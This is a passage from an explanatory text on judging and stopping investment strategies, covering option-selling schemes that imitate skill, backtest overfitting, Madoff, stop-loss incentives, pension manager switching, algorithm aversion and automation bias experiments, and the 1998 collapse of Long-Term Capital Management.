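Spreading money across several strategies may reduce risk less than their records suggest. Lo describes two funds whose results are unrelated except for a shared source of loss, which appears one time in 1,000. When it appears, its variance is ten times that of each fund's ordinary results. The correlation between the funds is then about 91 percent, although it is below 1 percent over a long record.

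### How an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one

Lo's fund used one particular trick. Foster and Young found more generally that a manager without any skill could, at least for a while, match any record that had no year below the benchmark.

*Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young, 2007), written for a general audience, describes their simplest case. A manager called Oz has a doctorate in physics and $100 million of other people's money. He finds an event that the market gives a one in ten chance and sells 110 million options on it at 10 cents each. Each option pays $1 if the event occurs. With the $11 million he receives and his investors' money, he buys $110 million of Treasury bills yielding 4 percent, enough to cover every possible claim, and spends the remaining $1 million on an office. Nine times out of ten the event does not occur, the fund reports a gain of $15.4 million before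 expenses, and Oz clears more than $3 million in fees. If he repeats this every year, he has a nearly 60 percent chance of going five years without the event occurring. Project Syndicate's *Hedge funds the sting is in the tail* tells the same story with a fall of more than 20 percent in the S&P 500 as the event, which makes Oz's business much like that of Capital Decimation Partners.

The general proof is in *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), and it runs as follows, leaving out the interest on safe assets:

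1. The manager picks a record to imitate, for instance 10 percent a year above the safe rate. Each year he has to turn $100 into $110.
2. He chooses an unlikely event for which a $1 option costs 1 − 1/1.10, or about 9.1 cents. He sells 110 of these options for $10 and now holds $110, enough to pay every claim.
3. If the event does not occur, the fund has the $110 it needs. If it does, the fund has nothing. In the model, option buyers pay at least the fair price for protection, so the chance of the event is at most 9.1 percent and the fund survives the year with a probability of at least 1/1.10.
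4. He does the same every year. The chance of surviving ten years is at least 1/1.10¹⁰, or 38.6 percent.
5. Until the crash, his returns equal the skilled manager's in every year, so no test of the returns can distinguish the two, and any fee that depends only on returns pays both at the same rate.

An unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one without knowing how the skilled one makes money. At fair odds, his investors gain nothing on average, since a 1/1.10 chance of $110 is worth $100. On a $100 million fund with the common fee of 2 percent of assets plus 20 percent of profits above the benchmark, he can expect to earn more than $40 million over ten years, about half what the skilled manager would earn.

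Investors have tried to write contracts that prevent this. Many funds have a *high-water mark*, so the manager earns a performance fee only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This does not deter the imitator, because his fund rises every year until it collapses. Postponing the bonus for ten years does not deter him much either. In Foster and Young's example, he then receives $43.3 million if the fund survives. The working paper calls this the expected payment, but the fund has a 38.6 percent chance of surviving, so the expected payment is about $17 million, which is still a large sum for a manager with no skill. Making the manager invest his own money in the fund does not change the ratio between the two managers' expected earnings.

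Any penalty for failure that keeps out the imitator also keeps out the skilled manager the investor wants. Suppose a manager must deposit a sum D, which he forfeits if the fund fails, and receives a fee F if it succeeds. Let X be the factor by which the skilled manager would multiply money over the fund's life, beyond the safe rate. He could invest the deposit for himself and gain D(X − 1), so he takes the job only if F is larger than that. The imitator succeeds with a probability of 1/X and expects to gain F/X − D(1 − 1/X), which is positive only under the same condition, that F is larger than D(X − 1).

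The argument assumes a manager who cares only about average earnings, but Foster and Young point out that a cautious manager could spread the risk over several funds. A more serious weakness is that an auditor who saw the options might recognise the scheme, although the manager could disguise it, as in Lo's second fund. The 2010 journal version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone, and that postponed bonuses and clawbacks fail unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies.

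None of this requires dishonesty. Foster and Young note that a manager who sincerely believes he has outsmarted the market exposes investors to the same loss. A program can do so without any intention, because selling puts scores very well if its designers set it to find the highest Sharpe ratio in data from 1992 to 1999.

### The best of many worthless strategies

A good record is even easier to get in simulation than in real trading. A *backtest* applies a strategy to past prices to see what it would have earned. A researcher who backtests many strategies and keeps the best one selects partly for luck. This is called *backtest overfitting*, and the chosen strategy tends to perform worse in the future than it did in the backtest.

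Over a single year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best of several will therefore usually look good. Lo puts its expected Sharpe ratio at 1.16 for five worthless funds, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty. For larger numbers of independent trials N, a convenient approximation is

E_max ≈ 0.423 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718N))

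where Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. This gives about 2.5 for 100 trials and 3.25 for 1,000. Longer backtests reduce the effect in proportion to the square root of their length, so over ten years the best of 1,000 worthless strategies still shows a Sharpe ratio of about 1. On five years of data, 45 trials are enough to reach the same figure. Small variations on one idea count as fewer independent trials, but a program searching for patterns can test thousands of variants in a day.

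Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction both for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. It replaces zero, the usual benchmark for a worthless strategy, with SR₀, the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to show. SR₀ equals E_max times the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

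DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)SR²/4)]

Here Z is the normal probability, T is the number of returns, and SR is the measured ratio per period rather than per year. The skewness s is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis k is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme results are more frequent. The result is a level of confidence that the strategy is better than lucky selection would explain.

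If a strategy has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months, or 0.43 a month, with normally distributed returns, and it was the only one the researcher tried, the confidence is 99.9 percent. If it was the best of 100, and the trials' monthly ratios had a standard deviation of 0.13, as they would if all the strategies were worthless, SR₀ is 0.33 a month and the confidence drops to 78 percent. If the returns also have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the confidence drops to 71 percent, well below the usual standard of 95 percent.

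The formula needs the number of trials, and the overseer can get that only from the people who ran them. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) complain in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that analysts rarely report it. They also show that when a market's past movements influence its later ones, an overfitted strategy can be expected to lose money rather than break even. A common safeguard is to test the winning strategy on data that was set aside, but MathInvestor's *FAQs on backtest overfitting* points out that researchers can repeat this test too, and that about one worthless strategy in twenty will pass at a 95 percent standard. The formula also can't account for a crash that is missing from the data, because its skewness and kurtosis are calculated from the same data.

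Live trading with a small sum, which Man Group used, avoids the problem because nobody could have chosen the strategy for returns that had not happened yet. The trial must run for as long as the previous section's formulas require. The commander whose planning system produced a plan that beat the staff's in simulation cannot run such a trial, but can ask how many candidate plans the system tried, since the winning margin is weaker evidence when there were more of them.

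### Checking a record without seeing the logic

Bernard Madoff told his investors that he bought shares in a basket of large American companies and limited the possible losses by buying put options on a share index. He said he paid for the puts by selling call options, which give their buyers the gains above a set price. In fact he ran a Ponzi scheme, paying departing investors with new investors' money, until it collapsed in December 2008. Harry Markopolos, an options specialist with no access to Madoff's books, had repeatedly warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission, most fully in a 2005 memorandum, but the regulator's own inquiries failed to uncover the fraud.

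Markopolos pointed out that Madoff's claimed trades required more index options than existed on the exchanges, which publish the number of contracts outstanding. A standard index option covers 100 units of the index, so at an index level of 600 it protects $60,000 of shares, and a manager with $10 billion would need about 167,000 puts. Madoff could have bought options privately from banks, but an investigator could then have asked the banks.

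The returns were also too smooth for the method. If the puts protect against losses beyond 3 percent and the calls give away gains beyond 3 percent, a fund whose shares fall by 2 percent in a month still loses about 2 percent, apart from the cost of the options. The S&P 500 fell in more than a third of the months in Lo's period, yet Madoff's investors saw hardly any losing months in well over a decade. Madoff said he moved into Treasury bills when conditions were poor, but to produce such a record he would have had to avoid almost every decline.

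These checks test whether the stated activity took place and whether it could have produced the results, and nobody needs to understand why the strategy buys what it buys to run them. Another such check is to ask an independent custodian to confirm that the assets exist. Madoff's clients had no such custodian because his firm held their assets itself.

Capital Decimation Partners would have passed every one of them, since its trades were feasible and its returns fitted its method. To find its weakness, the overseer has to ask what would happen in market conditions that the record does not include. The arithmetic above is enough to answer that for the first fund. The second fund's danger lies in trades it has not yet made, so the overseer could feed its program invented prices that fall by 20 percent and see what it buys. The overseer can do this even when nobody can explain the program, provided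 the owner allows the test and the overseer thinks of the right scenario.

### Behaviour near a limit

So far we have assumed that the manager trades as if no one might stop him, but a manager who knows the limit has a reason to trade differently. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (Nielsen, 2013) describes typical arrangements at a hedge fund. A trader starts the month with permission to run a portfolio that should lose more than 3 percent on only one day in twenty. After a loss of 5 percent in the month, that allowance falls to 1 percent, and after a loss of 10 percent it falls to zero until the next month. A hired trader who loses about 25 percent in a year reaches the *terminal stop*, when the firm closes the portfolio and the trader loses the job.

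Most traders stay well below their official allowance because of these stops. In Nielsen's model, a trader who wants the fastest long-run growth and must never reach the terminal stop behaves much as Hsieh's rule prescribes, keeping exposure proportional to the share of the portfolio that the trader can still lose before reaching that stop. Nielsen calls the region just above the stop a dead zone, because a portfolio there carries so little risk that it can hardly recover.

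A sound strategy in the dead zone takes longer to recover its losses because its manager has reduced its size, even if its forecasts are as good as ever. The overseer should therefore compare its profits with the risk it is actually taking. If limits reset every month, exposure can also rise again a few days before the reset, even though the strategy has not changed, because only a portfolio very close to its stop still needs to hold back.

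A manager may also respond in the opposite way. Suppose a fund is worth $90 and its manager will be dismissed unless it reaches $100 by the end of the year. Falling short by $1 is as bad for him as losing everything. Nielsen restates Browne's solution for the exposure that maximises the chance of reaching such a target. For an asset with a volatility of 16 percent, this exposure is about 2.4 times the fund's value with three months left, 4.2 times with one month left and 19 times on the last trading day. The chance of success on that last day is still close to 90 percent, but failure wipes out almost the whole fund, as in Oz's bet.

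The first manager has years of future earnings that end at the stop, while the second has already lost his unless he recovers in time. Political leaders who expect punishment for losing a war can have the same incentive as the second manager to carry on. The most dangerous instruction an overseer can give is probably to win back the losses by a fixed date. Foster and Young observe that ordinary performance fees have a milder effect of this kind, encouraging riskier trading as the date for meeting a target approaches. A manager who can restart at a smaller size after a stop has less reason to gamble beforehand.

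### Rivals who know the limit

Other traders can also exploit a known limit. In their 2005 theory of *predatory trading*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that when one large trader has to sell, others who know this will sell too and buy back later at a lower price. The price falls further than it would from the forced sale alone, and the seller receives less. The rivals may even profit from causing the forced sale.

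For example, a fund owns a million shares and must sell them all if the price reaches $45. The price is now $47, and every 100,000 shares sold lower it by 50 cents. A rival borrows 400,000 shares and sells them at an average of $46, which lowers the price to $45. The fund then has to sell its million shares, at an average of $42.50, which lowers the price to $40. The rival buys back 400,000 shares at an average of $41, returns them to the lender and keeps $2 million. If the fund had sold before the attack, it would have received an average of $44.50 a share, or $2 million more in total. Without the attack, it might not have had to sell at all. Traders at other firms were later accused of trading against Long-Term Capital Management in this way in 1998.

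Stop rules can cause such a fall without any attack. Carol Osler studied currency orders placed with a large bank and found that customers' stop-loss orders clustered just beyond round numbers. Exchange rates tended to move unusually fast after crossing these levels, because each executed stop pushed the price towards the next. An overseer who chooses an obvious threshold is therefore likely to sell when many others do, at a price below the threshold.

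Keeping the limit private and away from round numbers reduces both dangers. An overseer can still commit to the limit in writing, which keeps the protection Jeon and Masturzo value against overriding a rule under stress. Secrecy is harder for a large fund that borrows heavily, because its lenders know its positions and the losses at which they will demand more collateral, and some of those banks trade in the same markets.

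## How well investors and firms choose when to stop: records and experiments

Most investors have no fixed rule for leaving a strategy. They look at its recent results, question the manager and then decide. Several large studies have found that, on average, investors gained little or nothing by moving their money.

### Pension funds that changed managers

American plan sponsors, the organisations responsible for pension plans and endowments, hire outside firms to invest their money and dismiss those that disappoint them. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, studied these decisions by 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003. They compared each firm's *excess return*, its return minus that of a benchmark for the same kind of investment, before and after the decision. Sponsors tended to hire firms that had recently earned large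 excess returns, but on average those returns did not continue.

A May 2006 draft of the paper covers 8,204 hirings and 910 firings by 3,591 sponsors, slightly different counts from the published version. LeCompte reports in *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* that managers of American shares beat their benchmarks by a total of 12.0 percent in the three years before they were hired, but by only 0.7 percent in the three years after. Managers of foreign shares kept more of their advantage, with 15.5 percent before and 9.8 percent after. Large plans also did somewhat better than small ones.

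When sponsors fired managers for poor returns, the managers had generally trailed their benchmarks by too little to rule out chance. The draft paper reported that these managers then beat their benchmarks by a total of 4.3 percent over the next three years. The published version reports that excess returns after a firing were usually indistinguishable from zero, though sometimes positive.

The most direct comparison is between fired managers and their replacements. In their draft, Goyal and Wahal compare 660 such pairs and conclude that sponsors would have earned more if they had changed nothing. In the published version, they conclude only that the fired managers would have done as well as the new ones. Even if that weaker conclusion is right, the sponsors lost money by switching, because moving a portfolio costs perhaps 1 to 2 percent of its value.

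This result is unsurprising, since it may take more than ten years to distinguish even a good manager's record from luck, and sponsors were judging about three years of returns. But the averages don't show that firing is always pointless. Sponsors also dismissed managers for reasons other than returns. And a firm that collapses after losing its clients has no later returns to compare, so the most useful dismissals may be the hardest to find in the data.

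Other studies mostly agree. Institutional Investor reports that a group led by Scott Stewart found that the previous year's top managers attracted almost twice as much new money as the bottom ones. The top managers then trailed the bottom ones by 3.2 percentage points in the first year, and by 1.9 points a year over three years. The group put the total cost to investors at $20 billion a year.

Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020), in *Choosing Investment Managers*, studied a later period, 2002 to 2017, in which sponsors gave investment firms $1.6 trillion to manage. The firms they chose went on to earn significantly less than firms they could have chosen instead. Past returns influenced the choice, as did personal connections between the staff of the plan or its consultant and the staff of the investment firm. In the published version, they found that a connection helped a firm get hired about as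 much as good past performance did, but did not lead to higher returns. The study has no new evidence on firing, but it confirms the earlier result on hiring.

Consultants may not help much either. The 2006 draft found higher excess returns among sponsors that used them, but the investment writer Larry Swedroe cites a later study by Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez that found no evidence that consultants' recommendations add value.

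### What hedge fund investors earn

A fund's published return is what an investor would have earned by buying at the start and holding throughout. Kiplinger's *Is the "Smart Money" Really in Hedge Funds?* gives the example of a fund that gains 10 percent one year and loses 5 percent the next, for a reported two-year return of 4.5 percent. If its investors start with $100 million and, impressed by the first year, add another $400 million, the fund begins the second year with $510 million and ends it with $484.5 million. The investors have lost $15.5 million of the $500 million they put in.

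The *dollar-weighted return* is the constant yearly rate that would turn the investors' payments, each counted from the date it arrived, into the final sum. In this example it is −2.6 percent a year, although the fund itself made 2.2 percent a year.

Dichev and Yu (2011), in *Higher risk, lower returns*, made this calculation for hedge funds and found that investors earned about 3 to 7 percentage points a year less than the funds did. CXO Advisory's *Actual Return Experience of Hedge Fund Investors* reports that an early version treated capital flows into and out of the funds as a single stream of payments. By the end of 2008, investors had earned only slightly more than the risk-free rate.

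The gap between a fund's returns and its investors' returns reflects bad buying as well as bad stopping, because investors can fall behind by buying after the fund's best years or by selling before a recovery. A fund's returns may also decline because investors have put in more money than its strategy can use, in which case their buying causes part of the loss.

Leaving after a loss has a further cost when the fund has a high-water mark. If $100 has fallen to $80, an investor who stays pays no performance fee while the fund climbs back to $100. An investor who moves to a new fund with a 20 percent performance fee pays $4 on the same $20 gain.

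### Loss limits at multi-manager firms

Some hedge fund firms leave far less to judgment. A *multi-manager firm* divides its capital among many separate trading teams and moves money between them. The best-known example is Millennium Management. According to press reports, it has more than 300 teams, halves a team's capital after a 5 percent loss, and closes the team after a 7.5 percent loss. The firm does not publish these thresholds, and individual contracts may differ.

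The drift-plus-noise model gives an idea of how well such a rule works. Suppose a team's results have a yearly volatility of 5 percent of its original capital. The firm measures losses from the team's peak and restores the team's full capital once it regains that peak. On average, a sound team with a Sharpe ratio of 1 then reaches the first threshold after 2.2 years, and a team with no edge reaches it after one year.

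At half size, the team can lose another 2.5 percent before it closes and must gain 5 percent to recover. For a sound team, the chance that closure comes first is

(1 − e^(−θb)) / (e^(θa) − e^(−θb))

where a is the 2.5 percent, b is the 5 percent, and θ is twice the Sharpe ratio divided by the reduced volatility, here 2/0.025, or 80. The result is 13 percent. For a team with no edge, the chance is simply 5/7.5, or 67 percent. Over repeated drawdowns, the sound team survives for an average of about 28 years and the team with no edge for 4.5. A single limit at 7.5 percent, without the earlier cut, would close them after about 8 and 2.25 years. Halving the capital therefore spares many sound teams, at the price of keeping weak ones longer at a reduced size.

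Real teams may have lower Sharpe ratios, and the firm will still close some good ones. With 300 teams of equal size, each closure affects only a third of a percent of the firm's capital, which can move to another team almost at once. Closing a team therefore costs the firm only the difference between what that team would have earned and what its replacement earns, plus trading and recruitment costs. The firm can also check its limits against the histories of hundreds of teams, while a pension fund with ten managers has very little data.

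Multi-manager firms usually borrow heavily, which gives them another reason to cut losses early. But loss limits protect a firm only if its teams get into trouble at different times. When many teams hold similar positions, one market move can push them all towards their limits, and their forced sales make the losses worse. Similar crowding hurt quantitative funds in August 2007.

### Renaissance's outside investors in 2020

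The clients of Renaissance Technologies had a harder decision, because they could not move their money among hundreds of teams inside the firm. According to press reports based largely on letters to investors, the firm's main fund for outsiders, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, lost about a fifth of its value in 2020, and two other outside funds lost around 30 percent. That same year, Medallion, which is reserved almost entirely for the firm's own staff, gained about 76 percent, and the S&P 500 returned about 18 percent.

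Renaissance told clients that its funds had been under-hedged in the March crash, and that its models had then overcompensated, leaving the funds over-hedged during the recovery. It also said that models trained on historical data could be expected to behave abnormally in an abnormal year. The first explanation is useful to an overseer because records of the funds' positions could confirm it. The second would fit almost any result, even if the models had failed.

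Outside investors could not tell from the size of the loss whether their funds were still sound, since a drawdown of a fifth can be normal for a strategy with a low Sharpe ratio. They could learn little from Medallion's success either, because that fund trades faster and manages less money, so its methods can work while slower ones fail. They could reasonably conclude that the firm still employed very good researchers, but not that their own funds were sound.

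Clients had asked for at least $5 billion back by February 2021, according to press reports, and withdrawals continued after that. The main outside fund made money again in 2021, and those who had left missed that gain. Whether leaving was a mistake depends partly on where they moved their money. An American index fund returned nearly 29 percent that year, so investors who had switched to one had little to regret.

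### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Market records rarely show whether the overseer should have stayed with the strategy. Experimenters can choose a task where they know that the algorithm is better, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) did in the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and used eight facts about each applicant to predict how well they had done among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

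The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw how the model did on 15 applicants, another made its own forecasts and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and the last did neither. All participants then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own forecasts for ten new applicants or on the model's.

The model's forecasts were better than the participants' but far from perfect. Among people who saw both sets of forecasts, the model's average error was 23 percentiles and theirs was 27. People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than those who had not. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 among people who had seen neither set and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

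The effect also appeared in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, in which people predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Their predictions had nearly twice as much error as the model's, yet those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it. The result was similar in another study, where 354 people chose between the model and someone else's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain the effect.

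Across the five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both the model and the human make forecasts saw the model outperform the human. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it make forecasts, although in one of the four studies that allow this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

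This finding should worry anyone who runs a trading strategy that is right 51 percent of the time, because its overseer sees it make mistakes every day. The finding should be read with caution, though, because the stakes were small, participants had to choose one forecaster for the whole task, and it is sensible to lose some confidence after seeing large errors. Unlike the experimenters, an investor also cannot know whether the algorithm is still the better choice.

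*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. An overseer who can trim a strategy's exposure may therefore find it easier to stay with a sound strategy through a bad period than one who must either keep it or close it.

### Following an algorithm when it is wrong

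The opposite error is *automation bias*, relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft that were partly hidden and had seven or ten seconds for each.

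In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of these rounds. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, no better than chance, so it would have contradicted participants in about half of the rounds. If participants switched only when contradicted, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

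Willingness to switch depended on how much people knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into one index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. People with a little background seem to trust AI most, perhaps because they know what it can do but not where it fails. People who got every practice round right also followed the AI less often than those who got none right.

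A changed answer is not always an error, since the advice was sometimes correct. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, looked at wrong advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0 percent of the time. When only rounds with wrong AI advice were counted, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

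Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the comparison group switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. It is based on about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice in total, so it probably includes many people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with them.

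### Why overseers trust too much and too little

The two sets of experiments measure trust at different moments. Horowitz and Kahn's participants read a description of the adviser but received no feedback on its recommendations, whereas many of Dietvorst's participants saw the model make a series of errors. Before seeing any errors, people often favour the machine. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters relied on the advice less, which made them less accurate. Expertise can therefore lead people to ignore good advice, even though it can also protect them from bad advice.

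Both errors have killed people in war. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and to crews' habit of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

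The plan sponsors also trusted managers too readily after good years and dropped some after losses that could have been due to chance. Most of those managers were people, so investors can make both errors even when no algorithm is involved. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, investors are likely to abandon a machine sooner than a person with the same results, but the pension and hedge fund studies do not compare the two.

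In the aircraft studies, Kahn and colleagues also could not measure *errors of omission*, in which people fail to act because the system gives no warning. Participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation. Errors of omission are especially important for an overseer. A risk manager makes one by letting a broken strategy run because no alarm has sounded.

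## Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and quantitative funds in August 2007

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) lost almost 90 percent of its capital between January and September 1998, and none of its overseers stopped it in time. In August 2007, many computer-driven share funds had three days of losses that looked just as alarming, and those that sold missed a large recovery on the fourth day. LTCM's history suggests that overseers should stop a strategy early, but the events of 2007 suggest holding on.

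### A convergence trade

LTCM began trading in 1994 under John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at Salomon Brothers. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. One of its main methods was the *convergence trade*, in which a fund buys one security, sells a similar but more expensive one, and waits for the two prices to come together.

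Suppose the US government has just issued a 30-year bond that yields 5.00 percent. A nearly identical bond from six months earlier yields 5.10 percent, so it is slightly cheaper. Traders pay extra for the newest bond because it is the easiest to resell. They will lose interest in it when the government issues the next one, and the gap between the two yields should then shrink.

The fund buys $1 billion of the older bond and sells $1 billion of the newer one *short*, which means it borrows the bonds, sells them and has to buy them back later. For bonds this long, a change of 0.01 percentage points in yield moves the price by about 0.15 percent, or $1.5 million on this position. If all interest rates rise or fall together, the gain on one bond cancels the loss on the other, so the fund's profit depends only on the gap between the two yields. If the gap narrows from 0.10 points to 0.04, the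 fund makes $9 million.

That is less than 1 percent of $1 billion, so the trade is worthwhile only with borrowed money. The fund pays for the older bond with a loan secured on that bond. Lenders normally lend a little less than the bond's price, and the difference, called *initial margin*, helps protect them against loss. According to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, LTCM was able to negotiate an initial margin of zero.

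If the fund sets aside $40 million of its own capital for the trade, for a leverage of 25, the $9 million gain is a return of 22.5 percent. But if the gap widens to 0.20 points, the fund loses $15 million, or 37.5 percent of that capital, and at about 0.37 points it loses all $40 million.

A wider gap also makes the trade more attractive. If the gap reaches 0.20 points and the fund still expects it to fall to 0.04, the fund stands to gain $24 million instead of the original $9 million. A stop rule would force it to sell when the expected profit was greatest, and stops do worst when returns tend to reverse. This is a good argument for holding on, provided the fund can keep paying its lenders until the gap closes.

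### LTCM's size and its estimate of a bad day

LTCM earned about 40 percent after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and just under 20 percent in 1997. It then returned $2.7 billion to its investors, so it began 1998 with $4.8 billion in capital instead of about $7.5 billion. According to the official American inquiry, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the fund apparently kept its positions at the same scale. The reduction in capital therefore raised its leverage by more than half.

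By the end of August 1998, Long-Term Capital Management had assets of more than $125 billion, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. It also had derivatives, such as futures and swaps, with a face value of about $1.4 trillion, although face value is a poor guide to the amount at risk. Some of its futures positions made up more than 5 percent of all outstanding contracts in their markets, and a few well over 10 percent.

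Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had more than 60,000 trades in many countries and seemed well diversified. It claimed that its risk was similar to that of an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500. If the index has a volatility of 15 percent a year, a $4.8 billion fund with the same risk has a standard deviation of about $45 million a day. Such a fund should lose more than about $105 million on only one day in a hundred.

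*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007), which compares the 1998 and 2007 episodes, reports that LTCM lost $550 million on 21 August 1998. The loss was twelve times the estimated standard deviation, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. The estimate was wrong largely because most of LTCM's trades were versions of the same bet. The President's Working Group points out that the fund was generally betting that price gaps of many kinds would narrow.

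When ten equally risky bets that had been independent start to move together, their combined standard deviation more than triples. LTCM's models relied on data from calmer years, when gaps in different markets had seldom widened at the same time.

### The losses from May to September 1998

Published histories of LTCM put its losses at 6 or 7 percent in May and about 10 percent in June, with little change in July. These figures fit the Working Group's, which put the fund's capital at $4.1 billion at the end of July, about 15 percent below its January level. By LTCM's own risk estimate, the loss in May and June was about two and a half standard deviations, which was unusual but not decisive. A 15 percent drawdown limit would have stopped the fund at the end of June, when it still had about $4 billion and markets were much calmer than in August.

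On 17 August, Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky or hard-to-sell assets and bought the safest ones, which widened the gaps that LTCM expected to narrow. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August, or 44 percent of its capital, and was left with $2.3 billion. Its assets were still above $125 billion, so its leverage was now more than 50 to 1.

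Losses continued in September. The rescue late that month valued the original owners' remaining stake at about $400 million, so the fund had lost nearly $2 billion more in just over three weeks.

### What investors, lenders and regulators could see

LTCM gave investors and lenders balance sheets and income statements, which revealed little about its risks or how much it held in any one market. Investors accepted this because of the partners' reputations and the fund's record. Lenders also got a lot of business from the fund, and GAO found that they had failed to enforce their own standards. GAO reports that regulators blamed this partly on competition for hedge fund business and on the relaxed lending that usually comes with good times.

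Even a careful lender could not have worked out LTCM's total position, because each firm saw only its own dealings with the fund. LTCM borrowed against securities from about 75 firms and traded derivatives privately with about 50. Suppose a fund makes the same $1 billion trade with each of 50 banks. Each bank sees a modest position, checks it against its limit for that client, and plans to sell the collateral if the fund fails to pay. But the total position is $50 billion, and if the fund fails, all 50 banks will be selling the same bonds at the same time.

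Regulators did not see the problem any more clearly. LTCM's reports to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission did not reveal the danger, and until September regulators believed that the banks were keeping hedge funds' borrowing in check. The Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission also had little authority over the securities firms' unregistered affiliates, which were major lenders to LTCM. GAO concluded that regulators would have had to coordinate across industries to have any chance of noticing the risk. Only LTCM's own managers saw the whole portfolio, and they earned more when leverage was higher.

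Marking to market each day alerted these managers well before the capital ran out, but it did not alert the lenders, because it showed each of them only how much LTCM owed on its trades with that lender. When a trade moved in a bank's favour by $10 million, LTCM handed over about $10 million of collateral, and the bank considered itself safe. As long as LTCM had cash, these payments arrived on time, and the banks could not tell from them how little was left. Most banks did not demand extra collateral for what they might lose between a default and replacing the trade, so they had little reason to limit the size of their dealings until the fund was nearly out of money.

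Collateral then became one of LTCM's main problems. In September, lenders tried to value its trades at the prices they might get in a forced sale, which allowed them to demand more cash. If they had introduced an initial margin of 2 percent on all $125 billion of its assets, the fund would have needed $2.5 billion, more than its capital at the end of August.

### Why LTCM could not sell

A fund in this position should sell some of its holdings, but a large holder's sales can move prices enough to raise its leverage. Suppose the fund from the earlier example has $10 billion in the bond trade and $400 million of capital. It closes a tenth of the position, and its own trading widens the gap by 0.05 points. It loses about $71 million, nearly all of it on the part it still holds. That leaves $9 billion of bonds and $329 million of capital, so its leverage rises from 25 to 27. The sale would have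 reduced leverage only if it had widened the gap by less than about 0.03 points. LTCM held large shares of several markets, and after Russia's default there were few buyers.

Selling became even harder once other traders knew that LTCM was in trouble. At the beginning of September, LTCM wrote to its investors about the losses and said it was seeking new capital. Its troubles were a major topic among traders for the next two weeks. Any firm rich enough to rescue LTCM would want to see its positions, and most such firms traded in the same markets. Anyone who expected LTCM to sell had a reason to sell first, as in the theory of predatory trading. Accusations that rivals set out to exploit LTCM are hard to prove, because a bank selling the same bonds only to protect itself would trade the same way.

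### The $3.6 billion recapitalisation

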